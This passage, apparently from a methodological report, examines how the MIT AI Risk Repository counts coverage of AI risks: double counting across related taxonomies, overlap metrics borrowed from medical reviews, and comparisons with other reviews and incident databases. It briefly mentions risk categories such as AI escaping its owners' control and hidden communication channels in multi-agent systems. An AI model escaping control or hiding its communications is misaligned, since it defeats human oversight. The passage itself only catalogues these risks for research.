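| MLCommons benchmark, versions 0.5 and 1.0 | 6 and 6 | 4 |
| Deng 2023 and Sun 2023 | 5 and 6 | 5 |
| Hendrycks 2022 and 2023 | 6 and 6 | 3 |

The repository team knew that the three Weidinger papers were similar. In their supplement, Slattery and colleagues describe the risks in the 2021 and 2023 papers as "near-identical" to those in the 2022 taxonomy, and they used the descriptions from all three to write their coding rules. They still counted the papers as three documents.

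The overlap between the papers by Deng and Sun is easier to miss because one is a survey of safety risks in language models, the other is a safety test for Chinese models, and they have different first authors. But the same five people wrote both, and every subdomain in Deng's paper is also in Sun's. The two Hendrycks papers share a first author but only half of their subdomains, so treating them as one document would discard real differences.

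Two documents should be linked if one updates the other or most of their categories match, not merely because they share an author. Kasirzadeh coauthored Weidinger's 2021 and 2022 papers, which don't mention AI welfare, and Uuk's 2025 taxonomy, one of the two documents that cover it. Linking by shared author would put all three in one family and so reduce the weight of Uuk's taxonomy in the count.

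### Giving each family one vote

A simple correction divides one vote equally among the members of a family:

Weight of a document = 1 ÷ (number of documents in its family)

Corrected document share = 100 × (total weight of documents with at least one entry in the category) ÷ (total weight of all documents)

A document with no relatives has a weight of 1. The three Weidinger papers have a weight of one third each.

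Unequal performance across groups, such as speech recognition that works badly for people with some accents, appears in 12 of the 72 documents the team could code, or 16.7% (the published figure is 16%). Three of the 12 are the Weidinger papers. Counting each of these as ⅓ of a document reduces the 12 to 10 and the 72 to 70, so the share falls to 14.3%.

The last column of the next table also corrects for the Wirtz, MLCommons and International AI Safety Report pairs, which reduces the total weight to 67.

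| Subdomain | Documents | Uncorrected share | Weidinger family corrected | Four families corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compromise of privacy | 41 | 56.9% | 55.7% | 55.2% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 23 | 31.9% | 30.0% | 27.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 19 | 26.4% | 27.1% | 28.4% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 12 | 16.7% | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem | 12 | 16.7% | 16.2% | 16.9% |
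| Multi-agent risks | 5 | 6.9% | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| AI welfare and rights | 2 | 2.8% | 2.9% | 3.0% |

Privacy remains very common and AI welfare very rare, but the correction matters more in the middle of the list. Devaluation of human effort, which includes AI-generated work displacing artists and writers, falls the most of any subdomain. It starts more than five points above dangerous capabilities and ends slightly below, because all four families cover devaluation of human effort and none covers dangerous capabilities.

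Unequal performance and pollution of the information ecosystem each have 12 documents before the correction. Their counts differ afterward because all three Weidinger papers cover unequal performance, while only the 2023 paper covers pollution.

That 2023 paper also shows that the method of correction matters when documents in a family disagree. With equal weights, the Weidinger family contributes one third of a vote to pollution. Merging its three papers into one document would raise that to a full vote, as would keeping only the latest version. For the International AI Safety Report, however, keeping only the latest version would remove the vote for overreliance, which the 2024 edition covers and the 2025 edition does not. Keeping the latest version makes sense for a true update, which replaces the earlier text, while equal weights suit separate papers by one group.

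### When repetition hides or exaggerates a gap

Repeated documents hide a gap if they contain the category and exaggerate it if they don't. For example, the Weidinger papers make unequal performance look more common than it is among independent groups. They also make AI welfare look slightly rarer, because they don't include it but still count toward the total number of documents.

For a rare category, the two errors differ greatly in size. Correcting all four families raises the share for AI welfare by only 0.2 percentage points. But if the two documents that cover it belonged to one family, correcting for that would halve the share to 1.4%. If Uuk and colleagues published a second edition and the repository added it, the share would rise to 4.1% even though no new group had raised the subject. Reviewers with little time should therefore first check whether any of the few documents that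 cover a rare category repeat each other.

### Reviews of taxonomies that are also in the table

More than a third of the documents, 27 in all, are systematic reviews and narrative surveys that summarize other people's work. The repository excludes documents that only cite or discuss existing taxonomies, but a review that arranges borrowed risks in a new structure is eligible. If such a review takes a category from Weidinger, the category is marked twice in the table, once for Weidinger and once for the review. This probably happens often, since Weidinger's 2021 paper alone had 1,106 citations by November 2025.

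It is better to remove only the marks that a reviewer can trace to another document in the table than to remove all reviews. Six documents have "review" in their titles, including Meek's 2016 paper, one of the two that cover AI welfare. Without those six, AI welfare would appear in one of 66 documents, or 1.5%. Yet Meek cannot have taken the subject from the other document that covers it, which appeared nine years later.

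One document can also influence another through the repository. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), by Gipiškis and colleagues, appeared two months after the repository's first version and names the repository as the work it most closely resembles. The repository team added the document in April 2025, and it now covers 20 subdomains, more than any other document. Nineteen of those were among the 23 subdomains the repository already had when the document appeared.

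This resemblance doesn't prove that the authors borrowed their list. They omitted AI welfare, which the repository had, and included multi-agent risks, which it didn't yet have as a category. But as more authors consult the repository before writing a taxonomy, its categories will tend to become more common in the documents later added to it. A rising share for AI welfare could then partly reflect the attention the repository drew to it.

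### How medical researchers measure overlap

Medical researchers have the same problem when they write an "umbrella review", which compares existing reviews of a treatment. Two reviews may agree only because they use the same trials. *Digital Physical Activity and Sedentary Behavior Interventions for Community-Living Adults* warns that this overlap can hide a lack of current research or make old evidence look new.

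To check for it, researchers build a citation matrix, a table with a row for each original study and a column for each review. A mark shows that the review includes the study. They then calculate the corrected covered area (CCA), which *Effectiveness of lasers in managing dentine hypersensitivity* credits to Pieper and colleagues (2014):

CCA = (*N* − *r*) ÷ (*rc* − *r*)

Here *N* is the number of marks, *r* the number of studies and *c* the number of reviews. Every study appears at least once, so the formula subtracts one mark per study to leave only the repeats, then divides these by the largest possible number of repeats. By convention, overlap of up to 5% is slight, 6% to 10% moderate, 11% to 15% high, and anything above 15% very high.

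In an invented example, three reviews of AI risk use five earlier taxonomies:

| Source | Review A | Review B | Review C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taxonomy 1 | X | X | X |
| Taxonomy 2 | X | X | |
| Taxonomy 3 | X | | |
| Taxonomy 4 | | X | |
| Taxonomy 5 | | | X |

There are eight marks, so the CCA is (8 − 5) ÷ (5 × 3 − 5) = 3 ÷ 10, or 30%, which is very high. The overlap in real umbrella reviews can be much lower. *Therapeutic strategies for idiopathic granulomatous mastitis* found 113 marks for 97 studies in six reviews, giving a CCA of 16 ÷ 485, or 3.3%. It still took the overlap into account when judging how much the reviews agreed.

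An overall figure can hide which reviews depend on each other, so *Reporting of adverse events of treatment interventions in multiple myeloma* also compares reviews in pairs. In the example, A and B together use four taxonomies and share two of them, so their CCA is 50%. The CCA for A and C is 25%. For two reviews, the CCA equals the Jaccard similarity that Saeri and colleagues used to compare coders.

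The myeloma overview also adjusts for studies that appeared too late for a review to include. If Taxonomy 5 came out after reviews A and B, its two empty cells are not evidence of independence. Removing them from the denominator raises the CCA from 30% to 3 ÷ 8, or 37.5%. This adjustment would matter for AI taxonomies because most of them have appeared since 2023.

Researchers must also decide what counts as one row. *Comparative effects of CPAP and mandibular advancement devices in obstructive sleep apnea* merges duplicate citations of one study but keeps different studies separate. If Taxonomies 1 and 2 were versions of the same document, merging them would leave six marks in four rows, and the CCA would fall to 25%. Bracchiglione, Meza and colleagues (2025) devoted a whole study to such choices, *Impact of matrix-construction assumptions on quantitative overlap assessment in overviews*.

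### What carries over to AI taxonomies

The method works for AI taxonomies only if the rows are sources. If the rows are subjects, the formula measures how much authors discuss the same subjects, which they could do without reading each other. For example, the repository's coverage table has 24 subdomains as rows, 72 documents as columns and 607 marks. Applying the formula to it gives (607 − 24) ÷ (24 × 72 − 24), or about 34%, which is very high overlap by the medical convention.

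To build a useful matrix, someone would have to read the reference lists of the 27 reviews and surveys and mark which of the other documents each one uses. This is a modest task, but the matrix would miss authors who copy a list without citing it. The matrix could also record shared evidence. The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes two documents from the December 2025 update that base their taxonomies on reported incidents, one on 499 cases and the other on 135. If many of the cases are the same, the two taxonomies are less independent than their reference lists suggest.

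*Personalized PET Imaging in Gastric Cancer* treats overlap as a sign that reviews depend on each other, not as direct double counting, because it did not pool the original data again. A document share does pool the documents, by adding every mark to one total, so repetition changes the percentage itself as well as how confident readers should be in it.

The protocol for *The Influence of Sex, Gender, or Age on Outcomes of Digital Technologies* notes that medicine has no standard approach for addressing overlap in these reviews. AI researchers who measure overlap would still have to choose a correction and explain it.

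### Documents by the repository's own authors

At least four of the 74 documents share authors with the repository: Uuk's 2025 taxonomy, *Foundational Challenges*, and both editions of the International AI Safety Report, which Stephen Casper of the repository team helped to write. The shared authors may have brought the same ideas to both projects, though the documents don't necessarily repeat anything.

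The effect is largest for the subjects described as neglected in the repository. Uuk's taxonomy is one of two documents on AI welfare, and two of the five on multi-agent risks are Uuk's taxonomy and *Foundational Challenges*. Removing all four documents lowers the share for AI welfare from 3% to 1.5% and the share for multi-agent risks from 7% to 4.4%. The overlap makes both gaps look smaller, so it gives no reason to suspect the team of exaggerating them. The team could publish the shares with and without the four documents, and ask an outsider to code them.

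### Is repetition a form of endorsement?

Some repetition is informative. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report could have dropped any risk from the first, so keeping one after a year of criticism and new evidence was, to some extent, a new endorsement. A reviewer who reads 50 papers and decides which of their risks belong in a new taxonomy endorses the chosen risks in the same way.

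This is a good argument for counting repeats when measuring how much support a risk has among taxonomy writers, or how often readers will come across it. It is much weaker when measuring how many groups identified a risk independently. Keeping an old heading takes less thought than adding a new one, so a second edition is rarely as strong evidence as a taxonomy from another group.

Survey statisticians have a formula for cases between full independence and pure repetition:

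Effective number of documents = *f* ÷ (1 + (*f* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *f* is the size of the family and *ρ* is the correlation between its members, from 0 for independent documents to 1 for identical ones. Three Weidinger papers would count as one document if *ρ* is 1, as 1.5 if it is 0.5, and as three if it is 0. Estimating *ρ* for each family would be difficult, but the shares at the two extremes are easy to publish because they are the corrected share (*ρ* = 1) and the uncorrected share (*ρ* = 0).

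### What the repository does with repeats

The repository does not merge equivalent risks or group related documents. Slattery and colleagues don't describe doing either, and their discussion of limitations doesn't mention double counting. They exclude documents that only discuss existing taxonomies, which prevents some repetition. They also hope their review will reduce duplication in the taxonomies others write in future, but that would not change how the repository counts them.

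The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes every update as an addition to the collection, and new versions of documents do not replace old ones. In April 2025, the team added the 2025 International AI Safety Report and version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark, and kept the earlier version of each.

Keeping every entry is sensible for a public database because users may want to see how the wording changed between editions. The team could add two columns to its spreadsheet, one naming each document's family and one marking headings whose subcategories are also in the database. Readers could then leave out the repeats when they count risks and still find them when they search.

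## Whether other reviews find the same gaps

A coverage gap is more convincing if another team finds it with different documents and categories. Several teams have reviewed writing on the risks or ethics of AI, though most counted something other than taxonomies. They mostly agree with the repository that AI welfare is rarely covered. They say less about multi-agent risks, and they disagree about environmental harm.

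### What the other reviews counted

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) provided an early model for this kind of count, though they counted ethical principles instead of risks. They asked whether governments, companies and other groups were converging on the same principles. They found 84 ethics guidelines through Google, web pages that collect such documents, and reference lists. One researcher tagged the relevant passages with 3,457 codes, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles, and two researchers then grouped these into 11 principles. Transparency appears in 73 of the guidelines (87%), sustainability in 14 (17%) and solidarity in six (7%). Jobin and colleagues call the last two underrepresented.

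*The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (McLean, Read and colleagues, 2021) reviews research on AI with at least human-level intelligence. It includes only peer-reviewed journal articles, and a search in August 2020 led to just 16, half of them philosophical discussions. The review sorts the risks into six categories, such as AI escaping its owners' control or having unsafe goals, but gives no count for each. The gaps it describes are mostly in the research itself. Few of the articles use formal models, only three describe what the AI system would do, and none focuses on weapons or health care.

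*Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI* (Hagendorff, 2024) covers systems that produce text, images or other content. Hagendorff selected 179 papers, labeled their ethical arguments paragraph by paragraph, and grouped the resulting 378 issues into 19 topics. Fairness is by far the most discussed topic, followed by safety. Hagendorff criticizes the papers for neglecting animals, AI agents, and models that combine several kinds of media.

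*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) compares governments' and companies' lists of prohibited uses. Zeng and colleagues read every line of eight government documents from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI developers. Their taxonomy, AIR 2024, has 314 categories at the most detailed of its four levels. But 132 come from combining activities with types of personal data or with protected characteristics such as race and age, so the number of categories on a subject doesn't show how much attention it gets. For comparisons, they used the 45 categories one level up and gave half a mark for a brief mention. Four categories, including harassment, appear in every company's policy. No company's policy includes the disempowerment of workers, although a 2023 US executive order does.

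*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024; dated 2025 in the repository) covers harms that could affect whole societies or economies. Three people independently screened 1,452 records, and the team kept 86 papers. From a rapid reading of these, they listed 13 categories and 50 sources of risk. They published no counts by category, so their review can show that a subject appears in the literature but not how rare it is.

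The table compares these five reviews.

| Review | Unit counted | Documents | Categories | Second coder | Most frequent | Least frequent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jobin and colleagues | Guidelines that contain a principle | 84 | 11 | For grouping the codes | Transparency | Solidarity |
| McLean and colleagues | No count by category | 16 | 6 | Not described | Not given | Not given |
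| Hagendorff | Ethical issues, ranked by prevalence | 179 | 378 issues in 19 topics | Not described | Fairness | Writing and research, apart from a miscellaneous group |
| Zeng and colleagues | Company policies that contain a category | 24, including 16 company policies in 13 sets | 314, or 45 one level up | Not described | Harassment, privacy violations, sensitive data and other crimes (tied) | Disempowering workers |
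| Uuk and colleagues | No count by category | 86 | 13 risks and 50 sources | For screening only | Not given | Not given |

Recent surveys of AI risk taxonomies often include no counts. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) and *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* both describe earlier taxonomies one by one. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) makes a more ambitious comparison in its study of workplace AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals with some independence.

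La Malfa and colleagues started from job tasks instead of documents. They took 2,078 computer-based tasks from a US government database and had a language model, GPT-4o mini, write up to five risk scenarios for each. This produced 8,356 scenarios, to which they added 233 from reported incidents and a test of AI agents. They then extended an existing taxonomy of generative AI risks to 15 categories so that every scenario fit, and compared its coverage with that of ten established frameworks. Mistakes by agents make up 30.6% of the scenarios, and the erosion of workers' skills and oversight makes up 21.3%.

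They argue that existing taxonomies are too general to identify the risks of using an agent for a particular task, and that collections of past incidents miss gradual harms such as lost skills. Lost skills do fit in the repository's subdomain on human agency, which includes people becoming "cognitively enfeebled", so the difference is partly in the level of detail.

The scenarios seem realistic, since 45 workers rated 450 of them from their own occupations and gave an average plausibility score of 4.03 out of 5. But the percentages measure how often a language model wrote about each risk after being instructed which kinds to consider. Different instructions could change the ranking, so the 21.3% for eroded skills is not comparable with a share of documents.

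### Environmental harm

The next table compares the five reviews with the repository on three hazards.

| Source | Environmental harm | AI welfare | Multi-agent risks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slattery and colleagues | 38% of documents | 3% of documents | 7% of documents |
| Jobin and colleagues | 17% of guidelines, under sustainability | No principle | No principle |
| McLean and colleagues | One article, but no category | No category | No category |
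| Hagendorff | 15th of 19 topics | No topic | No topic |
| Zeng and colleagues | None of the 16 second-level categories | No category | No category |
| Uuk and colleagues | One of 13 categories | Part of a category that includes animals | Related items among the sources of risk |

Environmental harm ranks ninth of the repository's 24 subdomains, so it is hardly neglected there. It is probably missing from the main categories of AIR 2024 because the company documents are acceptable use policies, which tell customers what they may not do with a model. Customers don't control how a company powers its data centers, so a rule about it would make little sense. The categories that Rowe and colleagues built from Reddit posts don't cover environmental harm either, perhaps because people rarely notice a chatbot's electricity use.

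The documents' dates could explain the difference from Jobin's count. Jobin and colleagues stopped collecting guidelines in April 2019, before the public used large language models, while most of the repository's documents date from 2023 to 2025. But guidelines and risk taxonomies also have different purposes, and we can't tell from these two counts alone which explanation is right. If someone repeated Jobin's method on guidelines from 2023 or later and found sustainability in about 38% of them, date would be the better explanation.

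The categories don't match exactly either. Jobin's sustainability principle includes calls for peace and fairer societies, so some of the 14 guidelines counted under it may not discuss nature. Other guidelines say that AI should benefit the planet or the environment, but Jobin and colleagues put those statements under beneficence. The share of guidelines that mention the environment could therefore be higher or lower than 17%.

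McLean's review shows that a subject can appear in the reviewed documents but be left out of the categories. One of the 16 articles (6%), a 2018 paper by Pueyo, is about the environmental and social effects of superintelligence, but none of the six category definitions mentions the environment.

Reviewers can also disagree about whether a low count is a problem, and more accurate counts would not settle this. Jobin and colleagues consider the low share for sustainability especially troubling because AI uses so much energy. Hagendorff thinks researchers already focus too much on carbon emissions, citing evidence that AI systems emit less than people doing the same tasks.

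### AI welfare and multi-agent risks

Only Uuk's review has a category that includes AI welfare. That category, "Harms to non-humans", covers large-scale harm to animals and the development of AI systems that can suffer.

The other four reviews may include documents that mention a subject even if they have no category for it. Jobin's smallest principle has six guidelines, so a subject that only two or three guidelines raise could easily end up under a broader heading. One guideline calls for AI to benefit "all sentient creatures", which could include a sentient AI system. Another says that dignity belongs to humans and not to robots. McLean and colleagues include a 2017 paper on "suffering risks", outcomes worse than extinction, but their category for existential risks mentions only human suffering. Readers can't tell from the categories whether the paper also discusses suffering among AI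 systems.

The gaps that reviewers mention partly reflect their own interests. Hagendorff, who has coauthored at least three papers on animals and AI, points out that animals are missing from the literature but does not mention AI welfare. Slattery and colleagues draw attention to AI welfare but not to animals. A subject that neither review names as a gap may still be missing from both sets of documents.

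The reviews provide weaker evidence on multi-agent risks. Hagendorff reports that the literature concentrates on language models and image generators and rarely considers agents. But the keyword searches favored papers on those two topics. Of the 29 searches, 24 combined "ethic" or "risk" with terms for generative AI, such as "language model", "ChatGPT" and "Midjourney". The other five were about safety or alignment, and none contained "agent". Hagendorff also stopped adding papers in January 2024, when far fewer people were using AI agents than now.

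The exclusions in AIR 2024 have a similar effect. Zeng and colleagues wanted to compare legal prohibitions, so they left out the documents in which developers explain how they test models for dangerous capabilities before release. Those documents are more likely than rules for customers to cover AI systems acting together.

Uuk's review includes related ideas in its list of sources, such as harm from interactions between AI components and failures that spread through connected systems. The repository classifies the review as covering multi-agent risks, although none of the review's 13 risk categories has that name. One article in McLean's review even treats interaction as a safeguard and recommends a "mutually supportive community" of advanced AI systems.

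More recent work suggests the gap is closing, at least among specialists. La Malfa and colleagues cite four taxonomies of agent risks from 2025 alone, including the report by Hammond and colleagues. They object that these taxonomies treat agents as purely technical systems and neglect the people who work with them. Saeri and colleagues found a company document in which IBM warns about hidden communication channels in multi-agent systems.

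### How independent the reviews are

Four of the five reviews are among the repository's 74 documents. Hagendorff, Zeng and Uuk each have a row in its coverage table, and the AI Risk Repository's *The Risks Associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) introduces McLean's review as the eighth framework in the collection. The categories missing from these four reviews have already helped lower the repository's percentages, so citing the reviews as separate confirmation counts the same evidence twice.

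Removing the four reviews leaves 68 documents that the team could code. One of them covers AI welfare (1.5%) and four cover multi-agent risks (6%). Both counts fall because Uuk's review covers both subjects. The two subjects are still rare without the four reviews, so the gaps don't depend on them.

The reviews also share some sources with the repository. At least five of the papers Hagendorff analyzed are in the repository, including Weidinger's 2022 taxonomy and the overview of catastrophic risks by Hendrycks and colleagues. Uuk and colleagues chose their search terms after consulting eight main papers, at least three of which are in the repository.

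Hagendorff thinks this repetition also distorts the literature. Authors cite one another until a risk seems well established, even if little research supports it. For example, five of the papers repeat the claim that language models could help people create pathogens, but Hagendorff traced it to a handful of experiments that did not show the models helped more than a search engine. This assessment dates from early 2024, and newer models may have changed the evidence.

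Other researchers borrow the repository's categories. Saeri and colleagues used its definitions to classify company statements, and *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) repeats its definitions of AI welfare and multi-agent risks word for word. Such studies can test whether a gap also appears in other documents, but not whether a team starting without the repository would have created the same categories. Gaps in AIR 2024 can spread in the same way, because *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) uses its categories to test the safety of AI models.

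Jobin's review is the most independent of the five. A different team built its categories from older guidelines, and the review isn't in the repository. But even independent reviews can miss the same risks. Jobin and colleagues found no guidelines from individual countries in Africa or South America, regions that are also almost absent from the repository. If authors there worry about different risks, both reviews would miss them.

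### Matching categories between reviews

To compare counts from two schemes, reviewers need a crosswalk, a table that links the categories in one scheme to those in the other. The example below links some of Uuk's categories to the repository's subdomains based on their definitions.

| Uuk's category | Repository subdomain | Type of link | Information lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Governance | Governance failure | One-to-one | Little |
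| Economy | Inequality and job quality; devaluation of human effort | One-to-many | Which of the two a document covers |
| Harms to non-humans | AI welfare and rights; no subdomain for animals | One-to-many, with a missing part | Whether a document is about AI systems or animals |
| No category | Toxic content | Missing | Any count of toxic content |
| No risk category, but several sources of risk | Multi-agent risks | Missing among risks | Whether authors see interaction as a harm or a cause |

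Merging detailed categories is safer than splitting broad ones, because splitting usually leaves the counts more uncertain. Suppose 12 of Uuk's 86 papers discussed harms to non-humans. Anywhere from none to all 12 could have discussed AI welfare, or 0% to 14% of the 86. If instead we knew that four papers discussed AI welfare and ten discussed animals, the merged category would appear in 10 to 14 papers, depending on how many discussed both.

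Some categories are too broad for a useful link in either direction. Jobin's principle of non-maleficence appears in 60 guidelines and includes safety, security and the prevention of harm in general, so it could link to most of the repository's subdomains. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) has separate taxonomies for AI ethics and AI safety, and its safety taxonomy includes a category for agents that explore unsafe situations. That category would also fit under non-maleficence, but the count of 60 doesn't show how many guidelines discuss unsafe exploration.

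*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of AI risks in company annual reports, used links of this kind to test its own categories. It had a language model label 100 mentions of risk without seeing the study's ten fixed categories. The model labeled 96 of them and produced 107 different labels, many of them near-duplicates. Six groups of labels matched a fixed category directly, while two, data governance and model ethics, had only an approximate match. The other four fixed categories, including environmental impact, did not appear.

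The researchers found no sign of a missing category, but they acknowledge that the test didn't validate the four categories that didn't appear. The sample was small for that purpose. If 2% of all mentions concerned the environment, a random sample of 96 would still have a 14% chance of containing none.

Counting partial links can greatly change how much coverage a comparison finds. In Rowe's comparison, doing so raises the share of the repository's subdomains that the Reddit categories cover from 54% to 88%. One partial link connects competitive dynamics with misleading claims about what AI products can do. Competition may encourage such claims, but a post about exaggerated advertising needn't mention developers neglecting safety to win a race.

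A published crosswalk should therefore state whether each link is exact, broader, narrower or only related, and give coverage with and without the inexact links. Two people should make the links separately, for the same reason that two people should code the entries. When a finding depends on a one-to-many link, it is better to recode the original passages under both schemes. For AI welfare, this would mean rereading only the papers that Uuk and colleagues placed under harms to non-humans, if the team publishes a list of them.

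## Looking for hazards that the taxonomies miss

The coverage table has no column for a hazard that none of the repository's 74 documents mentions, and coding the documents more carefully would not add one. To find such a hazard, researchers need a list drawn from other sources, such as accidents, laws or interviews.

They also need a way to record items that fit none of their categories, because a coder who must choose from a fixed list will find a place for almost anything. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, had GPT-4o sort 2,863 risks that developers had described in the documentation of models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. With the repository's seven domains, 44% of the risks went to discrimination and toxicity and 37% to AI system safety, failures and limitations. When the researchers used a taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues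 that has no category for technical failures, over 62% went to bias and toxic content, because risks that didn't clearly fit anywhere ended up there. The second result alone wouldn't show that a category was missing.

A better procedure would let coders answer "none of these" and then have them search the repository's 1,725 entries for each item that got this answer. If an entry describes the item, some taxonomy already covers the hazard and the repository only lacks a column for it. Otherwise, no taxonomy in the collection covers the hazard.

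### Incident databases

Accident records are the most obvious outside list. Members of the public and specialists submit reports, mostly news stories, to the AI Incident Database. Volunteer editors review the reports and group those about the same event into one incident. In January 2025, the database had 869 incidents based on 4,406 reports, and by September 2026 the incident numbers had passed 1,690. *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* lists recent cases, including one in which medical transcription software added a false claim of drug use to an Australian patient's record.

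MIT's AI Incident Tracker sorts these incidents into the repository's categories, but its language model must assign each one a single domain and subdomain. Michaels, Saeri and Slattery (2026) acknowledge in *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* that many incidents belong in several domains, which limits comparisons with MIT's other data.

An earlier run of this classification covered 988 incidents, and the AI Incident Database publishes its counts for the five largest domains. The next table compares those counts with the repository's entries. The combined figure for the two smallest domains comes from subtraction.

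| Domain | Share of repository entries | Share of 988 incidents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 16% | 29% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 26% | 26% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 14% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 5% | 11% |
| Privacy and security | 13% | 8% |
| Human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm | 26% | 4% |

The tracker now covers 1,600 incidents, and the same two domains are still the largest. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the vast majority of incidents in the malicious actors domain are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. It also classes only 2% of incidents as pre-deployment, compared with 13% of the repository's entries. Problems during development rarely become news until somebody uses the system.

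Rao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared the same 869 incidents with 967 risks from an earlier version of the repository. Socioeconomic and environmental harm made up 18% of the risks but only 4% of the incidents. Misinformation made up 6% of the risks and 13% of the incidents, and malicious use made up 17% of the risks and 22% of the incidents. They conclude that researchers tend to overlook misinformation and malicious use.

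That conclusion is too strong if it means that taxonomies omit these subjects, since 73% of the repository's documents have at least one entry on malicious actors. The two distributions also have no reason to match, because a taxonomy needs to list fraud only once, however often it happens, while each reported scam can become a new incident. Incident shares are more useful for deciding which known risks need attention now than for finding missing ones.

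A risk can also be common in the taxonomies but rare in incident records. Only six of the 283 incidents involving malicious actors are in the subdomain for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, which has the second-highest document share. Another 193 are fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, and 84 are disinformation, surveillance or influence. Taxonomies include such dangers partly so that people can prevent them, so a low incident count doesn't show that the taxonomies exaggerate. Victims and governments may also keep attacks secret.

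Reading individual incidents that fit the categories badly is a more useful way to find missing hazards. In September 2026, the database listed two cases of American police officers who reportedly used a license-plate reader system to track a partner or estranged wife. The repository's surveillance subdomain covers influence on a large scale, its targeted manipulation subdomain covers gaining an advantage over others, and its privacy subdomain mainly covers systems that leak or infer personal information. A model would have to assign one of these, and the tracker's totals would then not show the poor fit. Stalking by people with authorized access might deserve its own category, but only a search of the 1,725 entries could show whether every taxonomy has missed it.

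Work with incidents has already led MIT to extend a list of harms. MIT rates the severity of each incident on a scale with 13 types of harm, ten of which come from a scale by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge and beliefs), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. These additions filled gaps in CSET's scale, but the repository's subdomains already include all three to some extent. For example, the definition of toxic content mentions child sexual abuse material.

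### What incident reports leave out

The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that its severity scale misses harms that accumulate gradually, such as job losses from automation. The scale rates individual incidents, and a slow fall in demand for translators has no single date, victim or responsible system. The initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* once reported no more than three incidents in any year in the domain of socioeconomic and environmental harm. Rao and colleagues don't think researchers are wrong to emphasize such harms, because slow effects take longer to appear and are harder to trace.

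Newer reports include a few more economic cases. In its roundup for May to July 2026, the AI Incident Database (2026) groups five of about 148 new incidents under economic, employment, pricing and profiling harms. These include disputes over layoffs and claims about software that sets rents. Each concerns a particular decision or product, so the database still has no way to record a change across thousands of employers.

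Reporting is also voluntary. In the AI Incident Database (2026) roundup for February to April, an editor describes the collection as a fraction of what happens. The editor had been searching news from Southeastern Europe and the Balkans for incidents the project had missed, and asked for more reports in languages other than English. A hazard that mainly affects people in countries with little press coverage could be missing from both the database and the taxonomies.

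The collection method strongly affects the total. The OECD runs a monitor that processes news articles automatically. In December 2026 it listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, 12 times as many as MIT's tracker. The OECD includes events that could have caused harm, so the two totals don't measure the same thing. A larger collection may also contain more irrelevant stories. TIME reports that Simon Mylius, who developed MIT's classification, is working with others on using disease surveillance techniques to interpret noisy media data.

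The types of incident also change over time. According to TIME, reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while incidents involving human-computer interaction rose, including cases of "ChatGPT psychosis", in which people develop delusions while using a chatbot. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that fraud made up a growing share of incidents each year from 2021 to 2025. Researchers looking for new hazards should therefore examine the latest incidents separately, since a total for all years could hide a recent problem.

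Some hazards can't appear in these databases yet. Nobody can report cruelty to an AI system in the usual way while people disagree about whether such systems can suffer. The earlier classification of 988 incidents used only 23 subdomains and had none for multi-agent risks, so its counts provide no evidence about those risks, the repository's second well-known gap.

### Mitigations, laws and policies

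A safety measure can reveal a hazard because whoever proposed it had a problem in mind. For example, a rule that protects employees who report faults implies that a company might hide those faults, a hazard that a taxonomy of harms could easily leave out.

MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* describes a public database of 2,206 measures for reducing AI risks from 47 frameworks, about half of them published in 2025. The team screened over 12,000 records and asked 104 experts for suggestions, which yielded 90 more documents to consider. It grouped the measures into categories and revised these after feedback from 45 experts. Language models helped code each measure by its purpose, the risk it addresses and who should carry it out, and the team compared their coding with human reviewers' coding.

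This database is less independent of the risk repository than its subject suggests. The team again excluded documents about a single risk, so a detailed plan for protecting AI welfare would not qualify. At least one source, the International AI Safety Report, is in both collections. The team also used an existing taxonomy to classify the measures by risk. Measures that address no listed risk would be the most informative for finding missed hazards, and the team could publish them separately.

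Laws and policies are further removed from academic taxonomies. For the first version of the AI Governance Map, MIT worked with CSET to classify more than 950 documents by the repository's subdomains. They first compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the rest. The subdomains with the least coverage were AI welfare, multi-agent risks, and the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort. All three were still among the five least-covered subdomains in a later version, which uses an MIT AI Risk Initiative snapshot from 23 March 2026.

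Devaluation of human effort is the most useful of these results for comparison, because 32% of the repository's documents cover it. Researchers often describe artists and writers losing income and recognition, but the governance documents rarely address these losses. The taxonomies already include this risk, so the gap is in the response to it.

These findings depend on an unusual sample and an imperfect classifier. Most of the documents are US government proposals in English, the majority of them federal. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the classifier tended to report coverage where there was none, especially when a document used general language about governance. This bias makes the low counts for AI welfare and multi-agent risks more convincing, because it would be more likely to hide those gaps than to create them, but it makes the high counts less reliable. The Initiative concluded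 that the classifier identified "governance failure" too poorly to support ranking that subdomain among the most covered.

The mapping also can't show whether the laws address a hazard outside the 24 subdomains. For example, a law against software that helps landlords coordinate rents might count as addressing power centralization or multi-agent risk. To identify a new hazard, someone would have to first determine what the law prohibits, then compare that with the repository.

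### Asking experts and the public

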